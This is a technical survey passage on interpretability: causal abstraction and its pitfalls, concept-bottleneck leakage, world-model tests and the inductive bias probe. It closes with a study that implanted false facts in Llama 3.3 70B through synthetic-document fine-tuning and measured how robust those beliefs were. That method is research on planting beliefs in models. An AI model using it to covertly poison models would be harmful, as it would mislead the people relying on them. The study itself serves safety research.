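DAS assumes that a variable occupies certain directions in the space of hidden states. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In place of a rotation, the alignment map could be any function that turns hidden states into new coordinates and can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm perfectly matches any network under five assumptions:

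- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a hidden state uniquely determines its input, so the map can act as a lookup table. After a swap, the mixed coordinates contain enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. The reversed map, rather than the network, can then compute that answer and produce a hidden state that makes the network give it.

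Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether such a map can be learned from data, since the proof shows only that one exists. They used reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for a small network with random weights, where guessing would get about 50%. They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm identifies which name is repeated and outputs the other. IIA was close to 100% in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million weights, although none of them could do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

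A high IIA from a powerful map therefore says very little about the network. The resulting dilemma can be set out as an argument:

1. The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on the alignment map.
2. Without a limit, almost any network matches almost any algorithm, so a match is uninformative.
3. Limiting the map to linear functions makes a match more informative, but only finds variables that the network stores linearly.
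4. Networks seem to store some variables non-linearly, and a linear map may miss these.
5. There is no agreed way to decide how complex the map should be.

The second step is probably the weakest. The theorem supports it in principle, but the maps people can train in practice have limits. On the equality task, even the non-linear map scored only about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, though Sutter and colleagues suspect a larger map would have succeeded. The fifth step is harder to answer, because researchers who use probes never settled the same dispute about how complex a probe should be.

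### Limiting and checking the map

One reply is to keep the map linear unless there is a good reason not to. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map where a researcher has grounds to think that the variable is stored linearly, and their results give this some support. As the largest Pythia model learned the task with the names, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored close to 100% from the start. The researchers found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into a formal argument.

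Even a linear map can give a misleading match. In the three-number example, a layer might hold both S and the final total T, while later layers use only T. The base state is (3, 6) and the source state is (9, 15). A linear map can rewrite (S, T) as (S, T − S), which gives (3, 3) and (9, 6). Swapping the first coordinate into the base gives (9, 3), and reversing the map gives S = 9 and T = 12. The output is 12, as predicted, even though later layers do not use this layer's value of S.

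The swap worked because the map tied T to S. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses this freedom to divide one system into different sets of variables and connects it to an old problem in philosophy. If a physical system counts as running a program whenever some mapping links their states, then almost every physical system runs almost any program.

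*Parasite Features* describes matches where the network doesn't compute the variable for the task. In these experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd hypothesis that Pythia-1b uses a plural verb after "the woman" and a singular verb after "the man". They applied a map to the hidden state, consisting of a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, and found a part that seemed to confirm the hypothesis. Copying this part from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The two dimensions that controlled carrying in Llama-3.1-8B came from the same kind of map, after a rotation alone had failed on that task.

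To detect these false matches, the researchers checked where natural inputs lay before any swap. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the matching regions, which produce singular and plural verbs. For the false rule about gender, all the sentences lay in the singular region, and the difference between men and women was at right angles to the direction that changed the verb. This check and ablation both help show whether a linear match reflects the model's normal calculation.

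Another reply is to compare the score with that of an untrained network. If a map scores 95% on a trained network and 94% on a random one, almost all of the score comes from the map. Geiger and colleagues made this comparison for distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. On random networks, IIA stayed near 50% when the hidden layer was small, but rose when it was far larger than the input. They concluded that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the scores for the larger networks suggest that this depends on the size of the hidden layer. The comparison would also probably miss the false rule about gender, because an untrained model has no well-organised directions for gender or verbs that a map could link.

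The third reply is to test the map on new inputs, which is especially useful for detecting lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's IIA was low. The earlier near-perfect scores also came from held-out sentences, but the names in them could appear in training. A test set therefore has to contain new values, not just new combinations of old ones. But the false rule about gender still worked on held-out sentences, so passing such a test doesn't rule out every false match.

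### States outside the normal range

An intervention may also produce a hidden state that the model would never produce on its own, and the model's response to that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that all natural states have two coordinates and lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also found unnatural states in practice when they tested sparse autoencoders, a version of DAS, and steering with a difference between averages.

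These unnatural states are harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but they can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to the states for B. The network then answered A every time, as expected, but for one of the two inputs it did so only because the change activated a neuron that no natural input activates. An unnatural state can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so testing a few contexts isn't enough.

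This is a particular concern for strong steering. In one experiment, Kazei steered Gemma so strongly towards refusing that its refusals provide little evidence of what normally makes it refuse.

Researchers can measure how unusual a changed state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural states. By default it flags distances above 2. That cutoff needs care, because if natural states followed a bell-shaped distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their typical distance would be about 64.

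Grant and colleagues try to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS training that keeps each changed state close to the average of natural states with the same values. In the addition example, a swap that should give S = 9 and c = 3 would have to produce a state like those for (4, 5, 3) or (2, 7, 3). In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the changed states more natural without lowering IIA. In simpler artificial tasks, it also improved IIA on new classes. The penalty lowers the risk of activating abnormal pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

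### What counts as an intervention on a variable

All these tests assume that the researcher changed only the intended variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines this assumption for causal models in general. It defines a causal model as valid under intervention if the model correctly predicts the effect of every action that we interpret as one of its interventions. A model's validity therefore depends on which actions we interpret as which interventions.

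Intervention tests can easily become circular. Suppose someone believes A causes B, and so predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. A colleague sets B to 5, and A changes. The first person can reply that the colleague must have intervened on A as well. If only actions with the predicted effect count as interventions on B, no experiment can refute the causal model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-looking rules for interpreting actions together lead to this circularity. One rule is that any action with the same effect as an intervention counts as that intervention. They show that dropping this rule can make the causal model testable again, for example if only actions that set a variable independently of its usual causes count as interventions on it.

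The same dispute can arise over a hidden state. If the network outputs 15 instead of 12 after the swap, a critic could conclude that it doesn't compute S. A defender could answer that the swap also copied c from the source, since 9 + 6 is 15. Training DAS is nearly circular, because it searches for whichever rotation gives the predicted outputs. The hypothesis becomes testable once the researcher fixes the rotation, applies it to new inputs and counts every mismatch with the algorithm's predictions as evidence against the hypothesis.

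## Comparing a network's internals with a specified design

Causal abstraction starts with a trained network and a guess about its algorithm, and a researcher has to search for an alignment between the two. Sometimes, though, engineers decide before training what the network should represent and which neuron should represent it. A researcher can then compare the network with the design directly.

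### Scoring a network against a set of rules

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with formal logic. A designer writes a set of logical sentences, called a knowledge base, and tries to build or train a network that satisfies it. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) define success using an encoding map, which translates each state of the network into truth values. In the simplest map, each visible neuron stands for one statement, and a value of 1 means that the statement is true. The network succeeds if it is a model of the knowledge base in the logician's sense, meaning that the states it settles into make every sentence true.

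A fidelity measure scores the network from 0 to 1, and the score must equal 1 exactly when the network is a model of the knowledge base. The definition doesn't specify how to score a network that isn't a model of it.

Their example is a network of two neurons, A and B. At each step, a neuron receives a constant input of 2. From this it subtracts 1 if it was on at the last step and 1.5 if the other neuron was on. The neuron is on if the total is at least 0 and off otherwise. If both neurons are off, both totals are 2, so both switch on. Their totals are then 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both switch off. If only one neuron is on at the start, both are on a step later. The network therefore always ends up alternating between both on and both off, and its fidelity to "A and B are both true or both false" is 1.

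Now suppose the designer wants two different rules, with graded truth values:

- "A or B" should be at least 0.75 true.
- "Not A or not B" should be at least 0.5 true.

Here "or" takes the higher of two values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. Each rule's score is 1 minus the amount by which its truth value falls short.

| State | Truth of "A or B" | Score | Truth of "not A or not B" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
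| Both on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both off | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The fidelity is the lowest score in any state, which is 0.25.

An all-or-nothing measure would give 0 both to this network and to one that settled at A = 0.74 and B = 0, which misses the first rule by 0.01 and has a graded fidelity of 0.99. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that treating any two different sets of truth values as equally far apart produces such a measure. Engineers can't use this measure to tell which of two imperfect networks is closer to the design, or as a training signal, because small improvements don't change it. With a graded measure, they can add a penalty for low fidelity to the training loss, and the network can learn a compromise when the rules conflict with the data.

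The graded measure depends on the worst state, however rare that state is. For networks with random outputs, Odense and d'Avila Garcez also define fidelity as the probability of being in a state that satisfies the rules. In one example, exactly one of two outputs should be on. This happens 46% of the time for one input and 80% for the other, and the two inputs are equally common, so the fidelity is 0.63. (The paper gives 0.37, which is the probability of breaking the rules.)

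A fidelity score is meaningful only if the designer fixes the encoding map first. As with unlimited alignment maps, an arbitrary encoding map would let any network match any knowledge base. Even with a sensible map, a score of 1 doesn't establish how the network computes its visible states, because the framework assigns no meaning to hidden neurons. The neurons that do have assigned meanings may also represent the wrong concepts. Suppose the rule is that a writer is either a novelist or a poet but never both. A network whose "novelist" neuron switches on for poets and whose "poet" neuron switches on for novelists would still obey the rule. Researchers call such cases reasoning shortcuts, and detecting them requires comparing each neuron with the concept it is named after.

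### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models are designed to allow this comparison. Given a photograph of a bird, the first part of the network predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and the second part uses those predictions to identify the species. The training data include labels for both the concepts and the species. If the network gets a concept wrong, a person can overwrite that concept's unit with the correct value, and the species prediction should improve.

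A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still violate the design. Units usually output a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". If the "black wings" unit gives 0.8 for crows and 0.9 for cormorants, it is right about both, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is called leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network improves its score for the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young".

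*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a standard distinction from information theory between sufficient and minimal representations. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains only that information. Testing how accurately a unit predicts its concept does not show whether the unit is minimal.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two measures of the extra information. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

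CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the concept's true value, ĉᵢ is the unit's output and y is the label that the network predicts in the end, such as the species. As before, I stands for information and H for uncertainty. Interconcept leakage (ICL) similarly measures how much more two units reveal about each other than the true concepts do. For both, the researchers average over all the concepts.

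One of their test tasks has two yes-or-no concepts, and the label is "yes" if either concept is present. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the first unit behaves as follows:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Output of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the unit always classifies concept 1 correctly. Knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, or 38%. Knowing the unit's output removes all 0.81 bits, so the unit's CTL is 0.62. The output also reveals concept 2 whenever concept 1 is absent, although the two concepts are independent. If the second unit matches concept 2 exactly, the ICL between the two units is 0.41.

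This leakage makes corrections harmful. Suppose the second part of the network ignores unit 2 and answers "yes" whenever unit 1 is above 0.25, which gets every case right. A person then replaces the outputs of unit 1 with the true values, 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The network now answers "no" in the second row, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score compares this accuracy with what the second part could have reached if trained on the true concepts. Here that is 100%, so the score is 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that no accuracy was lost.

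Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on images of three-dimensional shapes. Both had perfect accuracy, to three decimal places, on the concepts and on the label, but the first had an intervention score of 0.000 and the second 0.674. Their training differed only in the weight placed on learning the concepts, which was a tenth as large for the second network. A developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the first.

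The leakage measures detected the difference. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the intervention score ranged from 0.49, on images of skin lesions (the only medical dataset), to 0.84, on one version of the shapes. For an older measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another concept's unit, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL is clearly the better measure, but 0.49 is a fairly weak correlation. Researchers also have to estimate the information from samples, and how they estimate it matters. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the kind of classifier they used.

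### Whether leakage is always a fault

Most researchers in this field aim to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because the list of concepts is almost always incomplete. If nobody has labelled scales, for instance, a network restricted to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

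The main example is a task with 22 labelled concepts for identifying 200 species of bird. A network with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A second network, with 500 additional units that had no assigned meaning, identified 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

A person's corrections to the concepts often have little effect on networks with extra units like these, because the networks can get the answer from the extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by adding a training penalty. At each training step, the true concepts replace the predicted ones, and the penalty is the network's remaining error in predicting the species. This trains the network to use the concept units. With the penalty, the 522-unit network's accuracy improved as a person corrected more concepts.

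Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two networks use the concepts by listing the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two networks' lists had 4.31 units in common. The overlap was 4.45 between two low-leakage networks trained from different random starting points, but only 2.01 between the larger network and a network trained without the penalty.

This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage. It is weaker evidence that the two networks reach their answers in the same way, since 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The larger network's 26-point lead in accuracy suggests that its unnamed units matter a lot.

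Whether this leakage counts as a fault depends on the specification. The larger network meets a specification that requires it to respond sensibly when someone corrects a concept, but not one that requires it to decide using only the 22 concepts. A doctor who wants to know everything behind a recommendation would need a network that meets the second specification. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the network may learn to encode this in the unit for tumour grade. Correcting the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

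Espinosa Zarlenga compares this debate with work on sparse autoencoders, in which researchers accept that a model's activations carry a mixture of information and try to locate each concept within it. The comparison is reasonable, but developers don't assign named concepts to a language model's hidden states before ordinary pretraining, so there is usually no design to check an autoencoder's directions against.

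### Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can check a measure of fidelity by applying it to a network whose internals they already know. Parisini and colleagues did this with "hard" bottlenecks, which have no leakage by design because they round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on and their two parts are trained separately. CTL and ICL were close to zero on every dataset tested. The older measure was well above zero, and about as high as for networks with substantial leakage.

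The opposite check is to see whether a measure detects a network that is known to depart from the design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which introduces synthetic benchmarks for concept bottlenecks, reports both leakage measures for four architectures, each trained once:

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| CBM (standard bottleneck) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
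| ProbCBM (a probabilistic version) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM (an energy-based version) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM predicts the label from the image without going through its concepts, so its concept units don't have to carry extra information about the label. Its low leakage makes it appear the most faithful by far, but low leakage is evidence of fidelity only if the answer depends on the concepts, which a researcher can test by changing them.

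To test methods that try to recover a whole algorithm, researchers need networks known to follow one. The oldest way to make one is to set its weights by hand. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network of four neurons for the rules "C if A", "C if B" and "A is true". Neuron A is always on, and neuron B is always off because no rule makes B true. A hidden neuron h switches on if A or B is on, and C switches on after h does.

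Suppose an interpretability method reports that h represents A alone. The report is wrong, but it fits everything the network does without intervention, because B is never on. Turning A off and B on by hand would expose the mistake, since h would still switch on. Nobody could judge the method's answer with such confidence in an ordinary trained network.

Tracr, a compiler released by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, extends this idea to transformers by translating short human-written programs into weights. These weights are much tidier than those of trained models, so a method that works on them may still fail on a real model. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, aims for more realistic weights by training transformers to follow known algorithms. The training uses interchange interventions, the kind of swap used to compute IIA, and also penalizes any effect the rest of the network has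 on the answer.

Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, but we can be sure of their algorithms because someone wrote them into the weights. We can be only as sure of a trained network's algorithm as the tests used in its training allow, and the false matches in the last section showed that a network can pass many swap tests without computing the intended variable. Training a compiled network on data doesn't avoid this problem, since d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that nothing guarantees the rules written into its weights will survive.

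### Two networks that draw the same skull

For most trained networks, there is no known algorithm or ideal set of internals to compare them with. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied an exception, two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but compute it in very different ways.

Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the full picture, which shows its output for every possible input. Such a display would be impossible for a language model. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every position, so the researchers could draw those values as a picture too and see how the network builds up the skull.

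The first network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people evolved networks by choosing pictures they liked. The network's neurons use several kinds of function. A neuron that computes e^(−x²), for example, gives the same value at x = 2 and x = −2, so later neurons can use it to draw both sides of a face at once. The second network learned to copy the finished skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

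The evolved network's hidden neurons represent the skull's parts in an orderly, largely symmetric way. Kumar and colleagues describe its internals as close to "unified" and "factored", meaning that the network computes each regularity once and keeps unrelated features separate. The trained network's internals are "fractured", because several mechanisms do work that one could do, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect each other.

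Changing a weight can reveal this difference even though the two networks draw identical pictures. Suppose one weight in a unified network sets the width of both eyes. Increasing it from 3 to 4 would widen both eyes and keep the skull symmetric. A fractured network might have a separate weight for each eye, both equal to 3. Increasing only one of them to 4 would make the eyes uneven. If changing that weight also distorted the jaw, the network would be entangled too.

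Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights over a range of values and redrew the picture each time. Networks closer to the unified ideal were much better at varying meaningful features of the picture. A network trained only to copy the picture never has to produce these variations, so its score on that task doesn't measure how well it would handle them.

### Whether language models are fractured too

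Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models may have the same problem. If a model used separate mechanisms to do arithmetic in calculus and in physics, improving one wouldn't improve the other. They expect the damage to be greatest where training data are sparse, because there a model has to apply general principles that it may have learned only for particular contexts. Such a model could hallucinate in unfamiliar cases even though it knows the relevant rule in familiar ones.

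The skull experiment gives us little reason to be confident about this. The trained network was trained on every pixel of its one picture, so a general rule about faces would not have helped it. But a language model's training data contains only a tiny share of the possible sentences. A shared mechanism for addition would help the model with sums it had never been trained on, and training might favour that mechanism over thousands of separate ones.

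It is also unclear why the two skull networks differ. One evolved over many generations without a fixed target, while the other had a fixed architecture and was trained on one target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce fractured networks too, and they think gradient descent with a different objective might not. Language models are pretrained on one main objective, but their data cover a huge variety of tasks, so it is hard to say which of the two networks they resemble more.

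The mixed results on truth-probe transfer between tasks don't show whether the model uses one mechanism or several. A probe could transfer because two mechanisms write their results along the same direction, or fail to transfer because one mechanism writes along different directions in different contexts.

A more direct test would be to find the part of a model that carries a one in calculus problems, alter it, and see whether the model's sums in physics problems change in the same way. If they did, the model would probably be using one mechanism for both. If they didn't, and researchers needed a separate alteration to produce the same errors in physics, this would be evidence of fracture, at least for addition. They would have to repeat the test for many other abilities before drawing a conclusion about the whole model.

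## Testing whether a model has learned the laws and facts it was taught

Researchers could compare the networks in the last section with a design, or at least with an algorithm. Developers usually know what they want a model to learn, such as a law of physics or a historical fact, but not how its hidden states will represent it. They can still test whether the model has learned the law or fact by looking for it in the hidden states, or by giving the model new tasks that depend on it.

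### What counts as a world model

Researchers often ask whether a network that learned only to make predictions has a "world model", but they mean very different things by the term. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes experimentally testable criteria for having one.

Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera photographs the living room, and a network turns each photograph into commands for the motors. A world model here could be the robot's position on a floor plan. The plan leaves out nearly everything in the room but preserves one part of its structure, so when the robot moves towards a wall, its point on the plan moves towards the matching line. The network contains this world model if, for every state w of the room,

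g(h(w)) = φ(w)

where h(w) is the hidden state that the network computes from a photograph of the room, φ(w) is the robot's position on the plan, and g is a function that the researcher finds. In practice, the two sides only have to match approximately.

Both φ and g must be simple, and g is often linear, as in most probes. With no limit on g, the definition would be as empty as causal abstraction with an unlimited alignment map. Li and colleagues add three conditions:

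- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. A network trained to output the robot's position would have to represent that position, so finding it there would be no surprise.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it inside the network changes that aspect in a predictable way.

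A neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues described in 2017 meets these conditions fairly well. Their network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Here g reads the neuron's value. The world model is emergent, because the next character alone doesn't reveal the review's sentiment. It is also causal, because the network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at one and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero. It counts as learned if g is compared only with equally simple functions of the input, since no single character in the review reveals the sentiment either. But a count of words such as "great" and "awful" would predict the sentiment fairly well, so whether the world model counts as learned depends on which functions of the input count as simple.

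Word vectors can fail the test. Suppose a network's input lists how often each word occurs near other words, and a linear probe finds that the same direction in its hidden states leads from each country to its capital. A linear function of the word counts gives roughly the same result, so the network didn't have to learn the relation between countries and capitals. Li and colleagues apply the same caution to Gurnee and Tegmark's result on places and times in Llama-2.

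Accurate output doesn't show that a model has learned the laws it was taught, either. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, but Li and colleagues wouldn't say it has a model of the game.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for a law of physics without reading the hidden states at all. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the planet and the sun:

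F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems besides predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true positions the predictions explain, and 1 is perfect.)

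An ordinary probe might find a planet's velocity in this network's hidden states, but that wouldn't show much. Velocity is roughly the difference between two successive positions divided by the time between them, which is a linear function of the input, so it fails the "learned" condition. Vafa and colleagues instead study what the network infers from a small amount of new data. Every learner has to go beyond its data somehow, and the kinds of function it tends to settle on are its inductive bias. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of masses, positions and velocities. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

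1. The researchers specify the state that should matter, which here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They label 100 examples using a randomly chosen linear function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these labels, which means training it further, and record its predictions for other examples.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
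5. They check whether the fine-tuned copies give similar predictions for examples with similar states, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple learner that has the true state as its input.

The network did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. If the network had learned Newton's law, the search should have found something like m₁m₂/r². In one of five samples, it instead found

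F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't include the distance at all. The other four samples led to four other wrong formulas. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered the true law all five times.

The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network stored these five formulas as laws. The search could combine only six operations, including sine and cosine, and it returns a formula however erratic the predictions are. All five samples also came from one test set and one fine-tuned network, so the formulas may differ only because each fits different errors.

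### Whether fine-tuning tests what the network represented

The network may have failed because it lacked the information it needed. A small planet's orbit barely depends on its mass, so the network couldn't have worked out that mass from the positions. The oracle was given the masses as input. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, as gravity does, but the formula is still far from Newton's law.

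Another possibility is that the hidden states contained the right quantities but fine-tuning didn't use them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it need not build on a quantity just because a probe could find it. Results from the board game Othello suggest that this matters. Different orders of moves can lead to the same Othello board, so Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. A network that represented the board should give the same answer for the same board and unrelated answers for different boards. The table shows the scores for two transformers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last column shows their accuracy after separate training to judge which player has more pieces.

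| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart | Accuracy on counting pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |

The pretrained transformer did no better than the other transformer on the inductive bias probe, but it was far better at the counting task, which depends on the whole board. Pretraining must have taught it something useful about the board that the probe's scores don't reflect. Across all the networks tested, higher probe scores went with better results on such tasks, but the correlations varied from 0.46 to 0.97.

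The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for treating the same board alike and 0.36 for telling boards apart. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85, respectively. The probe therefore measures how a network adapts under particular conditions. Vafa and colleagues chose to measure adaptation because people often adapt models to new tasks, and because a standard probe can't show which of several decodable properties a network uses. They also found that the pretrained transformer was worse at telling two boards apart if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that the Othello networks use the set of legal next moves, having learned only enough about the board to predict it.

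Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the orbit network to find out why it failed. The network divides each axis of space into 7,000 bins and starts with a random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents position this poorly can't work out the distance r, which it needs to calculate the force.

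This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the probe tested only the network's input vectors. The network predicted orbits so accurately that it must have distinguished nearby positions, perhaps in later layers or in a non-linear form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be non-linear, but they show that better settings, such as fewer bins, produce a good linear one.

They then changed the network's design. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler would have done. With a very short history, it represented forces. The reason is that, for a short time step Δt,

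x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where x is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. A network that has only the last two positions still needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Two positions are enough only if every sun pulls equally hard at a given distance, as in the simplified orbits that Liu and colleagues created. In Vafa's simulations, the mass of the sun varied by a factor of ten.

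Both kinds of network can predict orbits, so accurate predictions of orbits don't show that a model has learned Newton's law. Even a model that can state the law may not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

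### Implanted facts

It is hard to study how a model represents a fact that may have appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model something false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured how much each functioned like ordinary knowledge.

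Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. To teach a model that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers started with several paragraphs about a world in which this is true. Another language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document, mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained the first model on all of them, much as in pretraining. Without the marker and the web pages, the model mentioned the false fact in unrelated conversations.

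They compared this method with two others. One put the false fact in a persuasive prompt, and the other, AlphaEdit, edited the model's weights directly. The false facts came in four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
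| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth" in three ways. The first was generality, meaning whether the model uses the fact when the task doesn't mention it. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document fine-tuning both did well on such tasks, except on egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did badly. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but was much worse at using the fact in indirect tasks.

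The second measure was robustness to challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Beliefs from the prompt often disappeared, while those from document fine-tuning mostly survived. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. Beliefs in the egregiously false facts were less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

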